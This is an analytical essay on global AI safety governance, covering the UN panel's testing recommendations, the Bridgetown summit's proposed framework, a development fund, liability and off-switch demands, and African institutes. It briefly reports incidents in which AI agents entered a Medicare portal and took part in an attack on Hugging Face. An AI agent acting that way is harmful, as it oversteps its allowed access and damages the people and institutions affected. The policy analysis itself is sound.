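The panel lists biological and chemical attacks by non-state actors among the subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. It says that AI is lowering the expertise such an attack requires, and that the size of the risk is poorly understood. That is a fair description, because the only large laboratory trial could settle little.

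### Testing the deployed system

The panel's most important recommendation for testers is that the unit of evaluation "must be the deployed system", which includes the model, its tools, its environment and its users. This is odd because the panel isn't supposed to prescribe. The panel cites a paper on the reliability of AI agents, but the recommendation is mainly a view about what tests are for.

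The view is well founded for accidents. Penda's results improved while the underlying model stayed the same, and the Hugging Face attack depended on both the abilities of OpenAI's agents and the tools and network connections they had found.

For deliberate misuse, testing only the deployed system could make a model seem safer than it is. A hospital's assistant may refuse every dangerous request, but an attacker can use the same model elsewhere, give it better tools and, if it is open-weight, remove its safeguards. Testers who want to know the worst a model can do therefore have to switch off its filters and push it as hard as they can, roughly as AISI and CAISI did with the American models in their hacking tests. The panel is right that testing the model alone is not enough, but model tests remain necessary, especially for weapons.

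The other difficulty is the cost of testing. Ten models used for twenty purposes in fifty countries make 10,000 combinations, and each may change with the next software update. No institute could test them all. The organisations that deploy the systems would have to do most of the work, while public testers check a sample and concentrate on uses where mistakes are serious. The panel also favours monitoring after release and wider use of incident databases. It notes that AI companies have no common standard for sharing usage data without exposing their users.

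### The call from Bridgetown

Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, a report in Noroeste, lists what the proposed framework would include:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
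- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put these into practice

The deadline is less firm than the headlines suggest. In Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), Guterres asks governments to "develop within the next year" a framework backed by independent oversight. In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report on his closing press conference, he asks them to begin discussions, which a government could do by attending one meeting.

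According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), Guterres wanted countries to use comparable assessments and common terms, share lessons from serious incidents and become better able to test AI in their own settings, but he did not ask for identical rules everywhere. The UN already supports a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions that could help with this. The first and last aims conflict somewhat, because a test that fits Barbados closely may not produce scores comparable with Kenya's. The safety institutes' joint language test dealt with this by giving everyone the same questions, which native speakers then checked. This makes results comparable, but it can't find dangers that nobody thought of in English.

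The proposal to report serious incidents across borders would probably do the most for countries that build no frontier models. It could prevent delays like OpenAI's in telling Australia about the Medicare breach. A useful rule would set a deadline, require each country to name a contact who is always available, and allow the first report to be incomplete. Governments have acted quickly before, adopting a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. But a government usually knows when one of its reactors has failed, whereas an AI company may be the only one that knows what its agent did. An agreement between states would therefore work only if each state also required its own companies to report.

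### Three billion dollars

Guterres has proposed a global fund to pay for training, data and computing power in developing countries, with a target of about $3 billion in initial commitments. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that the hosts' closing statement named no donors. Guterres had asked for the money in New Delhi nine months earlier, when he called it less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026)).

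The $3 billion would cover about a day and a half of the industry's capital investment, based on a projection cited by the UN panel that five American companies will invest about $770 billion in 2026. The sum is also small for the task. Divided equally among roughly 130 low- and middle-income countries, it comes to about $23 million each, whereas Britain started its own AI safety institute with £100 million.

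Safety work would also have to compete with other uses of the fund. In New Delhi, Guterres said the money would go to skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems", and he called it the price of spreading AI. A country could spend its whole share on computers for start-ups and still be unable to test a model. If donors want the fund to reduce risk as well as widen access, they will have to reserve part of it for testing and incident response.

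Private foundations are another possible source of funding. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* describes a white paper from the Emirates Foundation and the consultancy Oliver Wyman that asks philanthropists to fund independent evaluation and data in local languages. It says that less than 1% of AI investment goes to "social impact", but that category is so loose that the figure is not very informative. It is right, though, that an evaluation centre needs support for longer than a pilot project usually lasts.

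### Mottley's demands

In an interview, Mottley agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have an off switch for the laboratory's models. She wanted the off switch to be a condition of purchase.

The case for liability is strong when the agent is the AI company's own. The company chose to run it and could have isolated it better, while the bank had no say. If the company has to pay for the damage, it has a reason to spend more on prevention. Cases like the Mexican breach are harder because a customer misused the model, and the company would argue that the customer should pay. Enforcement is also a problem for a country of under 300,000 people. A court in Bridgetown can order a Californian company to pay, but if the company has no property in Barbados, the bank will probably have to ask an American court to enforce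 the order.

An off switch would help against only some dangers. If a faulty update made a chatbot give bad medical advice, the government could tell the company to suspend the service in Barbados. Clinics that had come to rely on the chatbot would then need a way to work without it. The switch would not stop copies of open-weight models on local computers. It also would not stop an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal, because Australia had not bought that agent and could not have cancelled it.

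Barbados has little bargaining power to get either condition, since a company could decline to sell there. The Caribbean states could bargain more effectively as a group, and regulators in a large market could be more effective still. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security to get access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If the European Union imposed that requirement, smaller countries might benefit from safeguards they could not have obtained alone.

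### Whether the United States and China have joined

Nothing agreed at the Bridgetown summit is legally binding. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, and that the hosts planned no negotiated outcome. After the summit, it was unclear which states would formally support the call. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from the United States or China, although the organisers had expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend.

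The same newspaper cites an article by Renata Dwan and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, who helped organise the summit. They write that neither the United States nor China supported earlier central safety initiatives. The record is a little more mixed, because both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The General Assembly approved the appointment of the UN's scientific panel by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and the United States against. The Trump administration prefers a voluntary code for American companies. Two Americans sit on the panel despite their government's vote, since members don't represent their governments.

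Without the United States and China, the framework could still help other countries test products, train staff and share warnings. It could not give independent testers access to an unreleased American or Chinese model unless the developer agreed. It would also not cover decisions about which weights to publish, or most of the risk from laboratory incidents. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* says international regulation looks like "little more than a pipe dream" while the two countries compete for the lead. That may be too pessimistic about modest measures such as incident reports, which would require very little of either country.

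The summit also had some value because it gave a place to countries that usually have none in discussions of AI governance. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue in Geneva had never taken part in a discussion of AI before. This is hard to believe if taken literally, but the UN's trade and development agency had also counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that were absent from the major AI governance initiatives. The next Dialogue is planned for New York in 2027 (GDN Online).

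### African proposals

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), Segun, Adams and colleagues propose five steps: policies that protect the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's harms, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security. They are concerned about dangers such as deepfakes in elections, job losses, and dependence on foreign companies for data and computing power.

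An African institute would have a clear advantage over 54 national ones because languages cross borders. Hausa speakers live in Nigeria, Niger and Ghana, and Swahili is spoken across much of East Africa, so one good test could serve several governments. Developers might also take a request for early access more seriously if it came from a whole continent. The African Union has built something comparable before, launching the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention in 2017 after the West African Ebola epidemic had shown how badly it needed one.

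But a continental institute would be better at testing models than at checking how organisations use them. It could find that a model mistranslates drug names in Amharic, but it could not easily learn whether people in Zambia can appeal against a lender's automated decision, because that depends on Zambian law and the lender's behaviour. Orembo, who also proposes a regional institute, is mainly worried about problems with how organisations use models. National regulators and courts would still have to deal with those problems.

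Kenya is the closest Africa has to a test case. It was one of the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and the only one from the Global South. Kenya took part in the joint language test, but its membership can give a misleading impression of its capacity. Segun and colleagues reported in August 2025 that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, so Kenya had joined a network of institutes without having one.

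African governments have mostly written their AI policies for purposes other than safety. A July 2026 analysis of these policies found that all of them included development goals, but their treatment of safety was uneven. Kenya's national strategy for 2025–2030, for example, has three pillars (digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation) and places governance among the "enablers" that support them. The African Union's 2024 continental strategy, however, makes reducing risks one of its five areas of focus. Policy documents are weak evidence of practice, since a government can include safety measures in a policy without hiring anyone to carry them out.

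### The danger of too little AI

These priorities are reasonable if poor countries' main problem is that they don't use AI enough. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that its spread, especially in the Global South, needed to speed up. Microsoft sells AI and would profit from faster adoption, but his argument still needs an answer.

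Delaying the use of AI also harms people, and a definition of risk that counts only what AI does wrong leaves this harm out. In Penda's first study, the tool prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits. At that rate, a clinic network with 100,000 visits a year would have about 7,000 more visits with treatment errors if it waited a year for a regulator's approval. Nobody would record these as harm from AI policy, because they would look like ordinary medical errors. The UN panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. When such screening is delayed, some people go blind for lack of a test.

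The best reply is that access doesn't guarantee benefit. In India, a care network already existed to treat the people the screening identified. Penda's tool made little difference until managers changed how clinicians used it. The panel also describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye. An ordinary chatbot improved their performance in mathematics practice by 48%, and a tutor designed to give hints improved it by 127%. On a later test without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had never had AI help. A ministry that measured only adoption or practice scores would have judged the ordinary chatbot a success.

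Speed and safety don't always conflict. A translation system that gets drug names right is both safer and more useful, and clinicians have little reason to adopt one that doesn't. The conflict is sharper when a government wants to use AI to take away something people already have. If Telangana had waited a year to cancel ration cards, it would have subsidized some people who weren't entitled to it, but some eligible families would have kept their food. Smith's advice is much better for tools that add to a service, and that people can ignore when they're wrong, than for systems that decide who gets the service.

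### Whether a wider definition weakens the work

People who worry mainly about catastrophe object instead that money, expert staff and ministers' attention are limited. If "safety" comes to include jobs, bias, water use and local languages, an institute can appear active while doing less about pandemics or loss of control. A company could also advertise better translation as progress on safety without changing its tests for dangerous capabilities.

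The UN panel's report gives this worry some support. One of its seven subject areas combines security, AI systems that act against human goals, and the environment in three pages, so cyberattacks appear alongside electronic waste. Biological and chemical misuse by non-state actors gets little more than a paragraph. The changing names of the AI summits also give the worry some support. The first, at Bletchley in 2023, was the AI Safety Summit, while Paris hosted an "Action" summit in 2025 and New Delhi an "Impact" summit in 2026. But the Global South can't fairly be blamed for this change, since European and American politicians had begun to talk more about investment and competition.

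Contrary to the objection's assumption, the two kinds of work often use different resources. A Hausa linguist who tests chatbots can't do a virologist's work instead, and a development fund is unlikely to pay for weapons experts in London. Bengio and colleagues left the broader social questions to bodies such as the UN panel, so the panel's breadth is less of a problem while their narrower report continues.

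Some of the wider work would also help in a catastrophe, including safeguards that hold in every language, quick reports of incidents and clinics that notice unusual fevers. It is also plausible, though untested, that governments are more likely to back strict rules for frontier models if the same negotiations deal with problems their citizens have now. But a broad coalition can agree on something too vague to restrain anyone.

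The two can compete inside a single institute or for a minister's time. When they do, separate budgets would be better protection than an argument over the word "safety". An institute could reserve a fixed number of staff for mass-casualty risks and publish those results separately, so that an improvement in translation could not hide a failure to test for weapons.
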